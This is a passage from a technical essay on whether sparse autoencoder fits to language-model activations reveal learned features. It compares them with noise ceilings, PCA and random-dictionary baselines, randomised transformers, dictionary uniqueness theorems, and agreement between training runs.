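Some of the assumptions favour the triviality charge. The count allows negative coefficients, a perfect search and an ideal arrangement of atoms, none of which a standard SAE has. A standard SAE would therefore score below the ceiling on isotropic noise, perhaps far below it, so exceeding the ceiling is a stricter test than beating the same SAE's score when trained on noise.

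The count depends most on the assumption that the noise is isotropic. If activations lie mostly in a smaller subspace, its dimension replaces d. With k = 160, 73,728 atoms and an error of 0.15, ρ reaches 1 when d falls to about 1,625. So if the activations were isotropic noise within 1,600 of the 2,304 dimensions, the count would no longer rule out the fit that Korznikov and colleagues report. Within the 800 dimensions of the earlier example, ρ would be 2.7.

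The variance of real activations declines gradually across dimensions instead of stopping abruptly, but the effect is similar, so a fit above the isotropic ceiling could come entirely from the activations' covariance.

The ceiling seems easy to exceed even without good atoms. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose atoms were kept near random directions, and these still explained 79% of the variance at layer 12, more than any dictionary of that size could explain on isotropic noise. The activations must therefore be easier to represent than such noise, even with atoms that training has barely moved. We can't determine how much of this ease comes from covariance by counting with d = 2,304. That requires measurements on the activations and on noise with the same covariance.

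## Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones on real activations

With 160 active atoms, no dictionary the size of Korznikov and colleagues' can explain much more than 73% of isotropic noise. A dictionary could exceed that limit on real activations just by fitting their unequal variances, so it would have to outperform baselines that also fit those variances before we could conclude that it captures anything more.

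### What principal components already explain

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the first k components explain 85% of the variance, they form a dictionary that reaches 85% with k active atoms. This dictionary is not overcomplete and uses the same k atoms for every activation, so getting the same result with an SAE provides no evidence about superposition.

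In some models a single component is enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten language models at their middle layers and found that the first component held between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2 it held 97%. The cause is a few unusually large values, called massive activations, in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the first position, and excluding it reduces the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7% even when the first position is excluded.

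The spectrum also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component holds 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that later layers needed fewer components than early ones to reach a given share of the variance. There is therefore no typical spectrum, and the PCA score has to come from the same layer and tokens as the SAE's.

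When one principal component holds most of the variance, an SAE can explain nearly all of the total and still fit the other components poorly. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. In Gemma-2-2B, the first component held about 78% of the variance at layer 13, and the next 64 held 48% of the rest. Together, these 65 components explain about 88% of the total, more than the 85% that Korznikov and colleagues' SAE explains at layer 12 with 160 atoms.

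That comparison probably understates the SAE's performance, because the two figures seem to come from different tokens. Delisle and Tan's own SAE explained 95% at layer 13 with 64 active atoms and an eighth as many atoms in total. Korznikov and colleagues' data presumably contained fewer massive activations. But the example still shows that a score of 85% means little without PCA's score on the same data.

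### Noise with the same covariance

PCA is a weak baseline because it has no more atoms than dimensions, so it has no extra atoms to choose from. A stronger baseline is the best dictionary of the same size as the SAE, applied to covariance-matched noise. To make this noise, one draws an independent Gaussian number for each principal component, scales it to that component's standard deviation, and adds the mean activation. The noise has no clusters, curves or sparse features.

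Information theory gives the fewest bits that can describe such noise with a given error. Let λᵢ be the variance of the i-th component, and choose a level θ. A component with more variance than θ gets enough bits to reduce its error to θ. A component with less gets none, so its whole variance counts as error:

total error = Σ min(θ, λᵢ)

bits = Σ ½ log₂(λᵢ/θ), over the components with λᵢ > θ

Textbooks call this reverse water-filling. Suppose six components have variances of 16, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 24. With θ = 1, the total error is 6, or 25%. The first component needs 2 bits and the second needs 1, so 3 bits are enough. If all six variances were 4, the total would be the same, but an error of 25% would take 6 bits. Using 6 bits on the uneven spectrum allows θ = ½ and reduces the error to 12.5%.

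The bit-counting argument that Jeong and Kim used for isotropic noise carries over. The choice of k atoms and the k rounded coefficients must together supply at least the bits that water-filling requires. With the variances scaled to add up to 1, the smallest error this allows satisfies

ε² = Σ min(θ, λᵢ) − kθ

where θ is the level at which

ln C(m,k) + (k/2) ln((1 − ε²)/(kθ)) = ½ Σ ln(λᵢ/θ)

and the last sum again covers the components above θ. The term kθ is the rounding error of the coefficients. When all the variances are equal, this is the isotropic limit again.

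The formula requires the spectrum. Delisle and Tan report what share of the variance outside the first component is in the next 64 components. If we assume that the variance of the i-th component is proportional to i^(−α), this share determines α (0.76 for GPT-2, 0.91 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B). Their results for adaptive PCA, which keeps the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token, can also serve as a test of this assumption, because we can calculate how well the method would do on Gaussian noise with the assumed spectrum.

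The table gives shares of the variance outside the first component. The SAEs have four atoms per dimension and 64 active atoms.

| | First 64 components | Best 64 per token | Best 64 per token, matched noise (calculated) | SAE | Ceiling for any dictionary of that size, matched noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 64% | 61% | 86% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 57% | 58% | 79% | 73% |
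| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 41% | 40% | 75% | 57% |

Adaptive PCA does about as well on the real activations as it would on the matched noise, which suggests that the assumed spectra are roughly right. It also means that choosing among principal components finds hardly any structure beyond the covariance. All three SAEs do find some, because they explain more of the real activations than any dictionary of their size could explain of the matched noise, by 4 points in GPT-2 and 18 in Llama. The SAEs had trained on these activations, but their errors changed by less than a percentage point on separate text.

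These ceilings depend on the tail of the spectrum, which adaptive PCA barely tests. If the variance dropped to zero after 1,000 components instead of declining gradually, the ceilings would rise to about 82% for Gemma and 76% for Llama, slightly above what the SAEs explain. The full list of component variances would settle this, and anyone with the activations can compute it in minutes.

The larger SAE does less well by this standard. For 73,728 atoms with 160 active, the ceiling on explained variance is about 89% for noise with the spectrum assumed for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 73% for isotropic noise. The SAE explains 85% of the variance in real activations, so the ceiling does not rule out that a dictionary of this size would fit covariance-matched noise equally well. The smaller, sparser dictionary gives stronger evidence, even though it explains less variance.

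Training the same SAE on the activations and on matched noise, then comparing the two scores, would be better than using a ceiling, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) came fairly close in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They fitted sparse codes to activations and to three control datasets, using a measure of sparsity that also penalises poor reconstruction. The token embeddings of several small language models came out much sparser than Gaussian noise. But all of the controls had the same variance in every direction, so the result could reflect covariance alone.

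Deng and colleagues also caution that their measures may work less well if features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. In their tests, the measures still worked with eight features per dimension. But a network with many more features than that could, in principle, represent them sparsely and still score no better than matched noise.

The shape of the trade-off between error and sparsity doesn't separate the cases either. If every activation were a sum of some fixed number of atoms, one might expect the error to fall until k reached that number and then level off. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth curve instead and takes this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but Gaussian noise would also produce a smooth curve.

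### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's success depends on learning its atoms. On two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, they trained each SAE design alongside three restricted versions of the same size:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions, and training adjusts only the encoder, which chooses the atoms and their coefficients.
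- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the random directions that decide which inputs activate each atom stay fixed, while training adjusts the thresholds and the atoms.

The random directions were drawn in two ways. Isotropic starts are drawn with no preferred direction. Covariance-based starts are drawn from Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations, then scaled to unit length. The main comparisons use the better start for each version, covariance-based for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the other two.

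These are the results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active atoms, averaged over three runs. The last three columns are for BatchTopK.

| | Explained variance, JumpReLU | Explained variance, BatchTopK | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
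| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

(For the frozen encoder with JumpReLU, the paper's main text gives 0.60.)

The frozen decoder with an isotropic start, which isn't in the table, comes closest here to a pure test of the triviality charge. Its atoms have no preferred direction, so for a given rule for choosing atoms, they fit activations and noise equally well on average. Choosing the 160 atoms with the largest positive inner products and giving them the best coefficients yields an expected score of about 43% for Gemma and 31% for Llama. With the two designs, the trained encoders reached 43% and 46% at layer 12 of Gemma, and 27% and 29% on Llama. So a random dictionary of this size, with a single-pass encoder, fits activations about as well as it would be expected to fit any other vectors.

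Drawing the initial atoms from covariance-matched noise instead of isotropic noise raises the frozen BatchTopK score from 0.43 to 0.57 at layer 12, from 0.40 to 0.56 at layer 19, and from 0.27 to 0.43 on Llama. This closes about 30% of the gap between isotropic atoms and fully trained ones. Covariance alone could probably close more of it, since atoms trained on the matched noise should fit that noise better than random draws from it do.

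With frozen encoders, covariance-based initialization had the opposite effect. At layer 12, it reduced the BatchTopK score from 0.48 to 0.11, and the JumpReLU SAE did slightly worse than always predicting the mean. The drop was much smaller at layer 19. Perhaps this initialization places most of the encoder's directions close to the few directions with the most variance, so the same inputs activate many atoms at once.

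### Which baselines match on which scores

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline achieves all three scores. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which explains 57% of the variance and scores 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 on probing.

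To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues chose 200 atoms at random from each SAE and scored them in much the same way as O'Neill and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini was given a description of each atom and 100 texts, half of which activated it, and had to guess which ones did. With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, each from a single training run. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its atoms scoring above 0.7. It is still surprising that some of its atoms are interpretable, because random directions determine when they are active.

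The probing test chooses the atom that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a news topic, from other examples, and trains a simple classifier on it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the soft-frozen atoms retain about 72% of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline with one atom and 64% with five. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates these scores, since some of its tens of thousands of atoms will correlate with a concept by chance. Their frozen decoders support this, because atoms held fixed during training scored higher than atoms that training could adjust.

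The editing test replaces some of the coefficients for one subject, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. At layer 12, fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the worst frozen version scored 0.40, so the test can distinguish dictionaries there. It hardly can at the other two layers, so near-ties in editing at those layers are weak evidence about the atoms. On Llama, for example, one frozen JumpReLU SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE.

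"Match" also overstates how close the frozen versions came to the trained SAEs. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, higher probing scores in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. The remaining differences could be real but too small to detect with only three runs per version. The results better support the paper's narrower conclusion that a high score on one of these tests does not show that training found the right atoms, because some dictionary with random parts scores nearly as high.

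### How much an atom can learn at a cosine of 0.8

Most of the near-ties come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose atoms are arguably not very random. Each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. At that limit, the atom equals 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its starting direction and u can be any unit vector perpendicular to r. Training determines u, which accounts for 36% of the atom's squared length.

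Being able to turn 37 degrees gives an atom a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions. Even the closest of 73,728 random starting atoms has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature, but turning 37 degrees towards that feature can raise the cosine to 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the atoms cannot match the network's features. They calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within any atom's reach is below 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶. The calculation is sound for exact matches, but a dictionary whose atoms have cosines of 0.67 with real features would still have learned a lot about them.

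Their own experiments with tighter limits allow a better test. The scores are for BatchTopK with isotropic starts, and the third column gives the highest cosine that the closest atom could reach with an arbitrary feature:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Squared length free to change | Highest cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
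| 0.95 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 100% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Freeing a tenth of each atom's squared length closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between frozen and fully trained atoms, and most of the gap in editing. Completely frozen atoms do badly on both scores, so the near-ties between soft-frozen and fully trained atoms depend on what the soft-frozen atoms learn within the limit. The reply therefore seems right about these two scores. In probing, frozen atoms score about as well as soft-frozen ones, so the original criticism still holds there.

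The same numbers fit the interpretation that Korznikov and colleagues prefer, which they call lazy training. They hypothesise that an SAE mostly learns to select from an expressive random dictionary and adjusts it only slightly, though they say they have not confirmed this mechanism. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training, when most atoms had hardly turned, and ended at 0.86. But the features could equally lie in the small adjustments. To test this, one could train soft-frozen SAEs from different random starts, subtract each atom's start, and check whether the remainders agree.

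### Explained variance and the model's own loss

Explained variance weights errors in every direction equally, but the network may depend heavily on a direction with little variance. Researchers therefore also put the reconstructions back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

Explained variance and the increase in the model's loss can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Pythia-6.9B explained 98.7% of the variance, but using its reconstructions increased the model's loss by 0.24 nats per token. Their SAE for Gemma-2-2B explained only 95.3% but increased the loss by 0.09. Much of the mismatch comes from the first principal component. Of the variance outside that component, the Pythia SAE missed 28% and the Gemma SAE missed 21%, which ranks them in the same order as their increases in loss.

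They then removed the first component before training and added it back to each reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, but the increase in loss fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats.

Korznikov and colleagues also measured the loss for their baselines. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder did modestly worse than fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them, but ReLU SAEs are the oldest and weakest of the designs compared, and the soft-frozen decoder also matched them on explained variance. So the loss results are no evidence that frozen atoms preserve the information the network uses better than their explained variance implies.

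A low loss wouldn't show that a dictionary's sparse reconstruction is nontrivial, because a universal dictionary with a small enough error, built without any information about the network, would preserve the model's predictions just as well. The loss can show whether the part of the activations that a dictionary misses matters to those predictions, which we can't determine from an explained variance of 85%.

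### SAEs on randomly initialised transformers

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and kept the trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse and trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 atoms per dimension, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. A smaller set of experiments with a billion tokens gave similar results.

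They compared five versions of each model. The main differences are in the weights and in the embedding, the vector that the model starts from for each token:

| Version | Weights | Embedding of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
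| Step 0 | As they were before training | As it was before training |
| Control | Trained | New Gaussian noise at every occurrence |

Heap and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model explain 100 atoms from each SAE and then use each explanation to judge whether marked tokens activated the atom. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

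Explained variance followed the same pattern. The randomised models were generally closer to the trained model than to the control, which SAEs often reconstructed much worse. The re-randomised models resembled the trained one more than the step-0 models did, perhaps because re-randomising keeps the overall size of the trained weights.

Heap and colleagues found that the trained and randomised models differed in how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed low, and many atoms were active on only one or a few tokens. For example, one atom in a re-randomised model was active on "small", and another on "tasks". Only the trained model had many atoms that were both active on several different tokens and easy to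 explain.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The input may already be in superposition, and random layers may preserve this, since a linear layer turns a sparse sum of directions into a sparse sum of new directions. Alternatively, random layers may create or strengthen superposition. They tested both ideas on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. SAEs needed far fewer active atoms for this data than for Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. After both had passed through a small random network with a ReLU, the difference was much smaller, mainly because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely.

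The same test on GloVe vectors, an older set of word embeddings, is probably the closest published comparison to covariance-matched noise. The GloVe vectors were again easier to represent sparsely than their Gaussian controls, but by a smaller margin than the synthetic data were. The controls match the vectors' mean and variance, but apparently not their full covariance. Matching the full covariance would have made the gap even smaller.

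For the transformers, a simple version of the first explanation may be enough. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Each position contains exactly one token, so the input is as sparse as possible, and the embeddings compress it into at most 4,096 dimensions. This is literally superposition, even when the embeddings are random. The SAE for the largest model has 262,144 atoms, enough for every token to have its own. A dictionary with one atom per token would represent every activation before the first layer exactly with k = 1.

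A dictionary with one atom per token is like the dictionary with one atom per data point, except that it also works on new text, because new text consists of the same tokens. The control rules out such a dictionary by giving a token a different embedding each time it occurs, and the fit gets much worse. Having one atom per token would also explain why the randomised models' atoms respond to single tokens. Deeper layers mix in information from other tokens, so a full explanation would need more than this.

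The results therefore count against the strongest form of the triviality charge, because SAEs of the same kind and size fit some activations well and others badly. For the largest model, no dictionary of this size could explain more than about 18% of isotropic noise. But if the fit is still good after every weight is randomised, it cannot be evidence of anything the network learned. It may only reflect repetition in language, and a researcher who wants to claim more has to compare the trained model with a randomised one. Heap and colleagues claim that the usual average scores can miss anything extra that SAEs find in trained models. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

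Random networks may do unusually well on text. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that individual words are rare and correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to any single move.

People who think sparsity is informative also point out that sparse atoms found in activations without labels are usually easier to interpret than principal components. Some researchers had expected the opposite, at least for the most important components. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because an SAE has many times more atoms than there are principal components, and each atom accounts for a tiny part of what the model does. People may also find rarely active directions easier to describe, whatever their origin.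 The atoms from Heap and colleagues' random transformers were easy to explain too, so the advantage over principal components could come from sparse structure in the text rather than from features the network learned.

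## Whether a good fit identifies the network's features

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents its features as particular directions. A dictionary could fit activations far better than it could fit noise and still contain the wrong directions, if a different dictionary of the same size fits the activations equally well. People who think a good fit is the wrong claim to test therefore ask whether the activations determine the dictionary. They usually do if the fit is exact, but the theorems that show this do not apply when errors are as large as those of real SAEs.

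### When an exact sparse representation is unique

With the four atoms in the plane from the earlier example, six different pairs rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but only one atom, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, rebuilds (5, 5) by itself. This difference comes from the dictionary's spark, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The spark here is 3, because no two atoms are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

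Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, used the spark to show when a sparse representation is unique. If a vector has an exact representation with fewer than spark/2 atoms, every other exact representation uses more atoms. To see why, suppose two different lists of coefficients, z and z′, each have at most k nonzero entries and give the same vector, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the atoms with nonzero entries in z − z′ are linearly dependent. There are at most 2k of these atoms, so this is impossible if 2k is less than the spark.

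In the plane, the theorem covers k = 1 but not k = 2. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) adds that the condition is also necessary for uniqueness to hold for every vector.

The spark is at most d + 1, and it equals d + 1 if every set of d atoms is linearly independent, as random atoms almost surely are. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) notes that representations with up to d/2 atoms are then unique. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs on Gemma-2-2B use 160 atoms, far fewer than d/2, which is 1,152.

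Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the spark of a large dictionary. A faster test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) states that an exact representation with k active atoms is unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Among any 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.0205, so the test can never guarantee uniqueness for more than 24 active atoms. With random atoms, the largest cosine is about 0.13 and the limit drops to four. These limits are very conservative because they allow for the worst possible combination of atoms. According to *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), a typical sparse sum of randomly chosen atoms is unlikely to have another equally sparse representation, even when k is nearly proportional to d.

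An exact fit would also answer the objection that a good fit is trivial. A finite dictionary has finitely many sets of k atoms, and each set spans a subspace of at most k dimensions. If k is less than d, these subspaces have zero volume, so a new isotropic vector lies in one of them with probability zero, however large m is. The universal dictionaries constructed earlier all work only if some error is allowed.

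### When exact data determine the dictionary

The spark theorem applies to a known dictionary, but SAE researchers also have to learn the dictionary. They need to know whether a different set of m atoms could represent each of the same activations with k atoms. Relabelling or rescaling the atoms doesn't count as a difference.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (2006) that enough varied, exactly sparse data rule out a second dictionary if both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer proved the same result in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), requiring only that the second dictionary also have m atoms.

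The case k = 1 is easy. Suppose the data include a multiple of every true atom, and a second dictionary represents each of these multiples with one of its own atoms. Each true atom is then parallel to an atom in the second dictionary. No two true atoms can be parallel to the same one, because they would then be parallel to each other and violate the spark condition. Since both dictionaries have m atoms, they must be the same.

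For larger k, the argument compares subspaces instead of single atoms:

1. Generate k·C(m,k) varied data vectors from each set of k true atoms, where C(m,k) is again the number of such sets.
2. The second dictionary also has only C(m,k) sets, so one of them must represent at least k of those vectors.
3. Any k of the vectors span the whole subspace of the true set. The second dictionary's set spans at most k dimensions, so its subspace must be the same.
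4. This holds for every true set, and the atoms can be recovered from the places where the subspaces meet.

With k = 2, for example, each pair of atoms spans a plane. If the spark condition holds, two planes that share an atom meet along that atom's line, and two planes that share no atom meet only at the origin. The lines where planes meet therefore give the atoms' directions.

Hillar and Sommer conclude that any sparse method that reconstructs such data recovers the original atoms and coefficients. Under these assumptions, a perfect fit identifies the features. This is the best theoretical support for reading features off an SAE, but the theorem requires a lot of data. Even the version with randomly drawn coefficients uses k + 1 vectors from every set of k atoms, which would be about 10⁴⁹⁶ activations for the Gemma SAEs. That many is sufficient but probably far more than necessary. *On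 the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) reports simulations of small cases in which the probability of success approached 1 with a small fraction of the data that their own theorem requires.

### What an error of 15% does to uniqueness

The spark argument requires Dz and Dz′ to be equal. If they only need to be close to the same activation, their difference can be nonzero. At an error of 15%, each reconstruction can be 23 degrees from the activation, so two of them can be 46 degrees apart. At 30%, they can be 66 degrees apart.

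Suppose the plane contains ten evenly spaced atoms. An exact representation with one atom is unique, but if we allow an error of 15%, two or three atoms are close enough to any vector. The number of alternatives can be much larger in higher dimensions. The earlier dictionary of 5,400 random atoms in 100 dimensions has a spark of 101, so an exact representation with 20 atoms is unique. But if we allow an error of up to 10%, roughly 10²⁵ other sets of 20 atoms also fit the same vector.

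The Gemma SAEs are in a better position because their counting ratio at layer 12 is 0.65, so an unrelated set of 160 atoms would almost never fit an isotropic vector with an error of 15% by chance. But a set that shares most of its atoms with the original can fit almost as well. An active atom accounts on average for only about half a percent of the squared length, so exchanging a few of the weaker ones barely changes the error. Real activations are also much easier to fit than isotropic vectors, so more alternative sets could fit them.

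Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that sparse representation is generally unstable when the data are noisy, but prove that it can be stable if the representation is sparse enough and the dictionary is favourably structured. Garfinkle and Hillar extend stability to unknown dictionaries. They prove that if a second dictionary reproduces the noiseless data to within a distance ε, and ε is below a threshold, then its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε.

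A simple example shows why the theorem needs an error threshold. Suppose two data vectors are perpendicular atoms of unit length. Replacing both atoms with their average gives each vector a squared error of 0.5. The new dictionary contains neither original atom and has room for another. This error is exactly the theorem's threshold for k = 1 and perpendicular atoms of unit length, so an error of 15% would be acceptable.

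At k = 160, the theorem allows far less error. If the activations and atoms all have unit length, the paper's constants imply that the squared error must be below 1/2,880, or about 0.035%, even on the most favourable assumptions. The Gemma SAEs' error is more than 400 times larger. Garfinkle and Hillar stress that their conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and that they allow for the worst possible noise, whereas random noise in high dimensions might do much less damage. So the theorem doesn't establish whether the SAEs have the right atoms.

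Two of the theorem's other assumptions are doubtful for SAEs. It assumes that the data are exactly sparse sums plus noise, but the 15% that an SAE misses might consist of further features. It also requires a limit on the number of atoms, because without one, a dictionary could simply copy every data point. Each atom beyond the number of true features reduces the number of features that the theorem guarantees by at least one. A dictionary with twice as many atoms as features therefore has no guarantee, and nobody knows how many features a language model has.

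### A recovery test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues knew the 3,200 directions behind their synthetic vectors, so they could compare the atoms with them directly. Each active feature had a positive coefficient, usually near 1. Earlier tests of this sort had typically used only about two features per dimension. The team trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of atoms and the correct average number active, 20. They measured recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the closest atom.

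In one version of the test, all features were equally common. Three of the designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one), explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. The TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 atoms for every vector, recovered 99.9% of the features.

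By the same calculation as for the frozen decoders, choosing 20 of 3,200 random atoms in a single pass explains about 68% of the variance. The 67% explained by the three SAEs that failed was therefore not a good sign, since a dictionary that had learned nothing would fit the data about as well.

TopK's success shows that the data did determine the dictionary. It found the features at 32 atoms per dimension, with a single-pass encoder and a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁵³ vectors that Hillar and Sommer's theorem would require. The other designs learned from the same data, so they failed because of how they were trained, not because the features were impossible to identify. These results give some hope that SAEs could find a network's sparse features, if it has them, but less support for inferring from a moderate explained variance that they have done so.

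Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit, which leaves training fewer alternative representations to find. BatchTopK, by contrast, can use 30 atoms for one vector and 10 for another. This explanation has some theoretical support. K-SVD, an older dictionary learning algorithm, also fixes the number of atoms per vector. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* gives conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the error that K-SVD minimises, though training could still settle in a different minimum.

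An SAE can learn the right atoms and still use the wrong ones for a given vector. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, many inactive features have large inner products with any given vector. By a rough calculation, selecting the 20 true atoms with the largest inner products would find only about seven of the 20 active features. A trained encoder might do somewhat better, but most of the features it selects could still be wrong even if the dictionary is almost perfect.

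In the other version of the test, some features were much more common than others. The most common could occur about once in 16 vectors and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three SAEs recovered 7–9%. The features that each SAE recovered were almost all common ones.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rarely it occurs. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99% of all the times a feature was active, and the other SAEs' 7–9% would account for 50–59%. In that case, TopK's missing 57% would be a minor loss for describing typical activations, but a serious one for anybody who wants a complete list of what a model represents.

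TopK's advantage doesn't seem to carry over to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen parts stayed competitive with the fully trained one, and the same was true of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified test, in which features also occur independently of one another. Alternatively, real activations may not be sums of about k directions plus a little noise, in which case there would be no correct dictionary for TopK to find.

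### Agreement between training runs

Without a list of the true features, researchers can still check an SAE by training it twice from different random starts. If the activations determine the dictionary and training finds it, both runs should learn the same atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar recount a precedent in which many algorithms, trained on different collections of natural images, learned similar atoms that resemble small striped patches. This agreement suggested that the atoms were in some sense canonical.

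Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement among SAEs. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialisation. They matched the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods produced the same pair and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

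In SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. In smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 atoms, they shared 42%. These matches can't be chance, since in 4,096 dimensions the closest of 131,000 random directions to a given atom typically has a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. The data therefore determine some of the atoms but not most of them.

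The 30% overlap also limits how much of a fixed list of features the SAEs could have found. Suppose the model had exactly as many features as the SAE has atoms, and each of the two runs found a fraction p of them. The runs would then share at least a fraction 2p − 1 of the features. If they share 30%, p is at most 65%.

Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of atoms or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. On real activations, SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the coefficients agreed more than TopK SAEs, even though the TopK design had recovered nearly every synthetic feature. Earlier work had found that smaller SAEs of the ReLU kind shared over 90% of their features on GPT-2.

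### Whether different dictionaries can each contain real features

Two runs could find different features that are all real if the model has far more features than any SAE has atoms. Paulo and Belrose provide some evidence for this. One run had an atom for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with an interpretability score of 0.865 (guessing would score 0.5). The atom matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. A significant share of the atoms found in only one run had high interpretability scores, although shared atoms scored higher on average.

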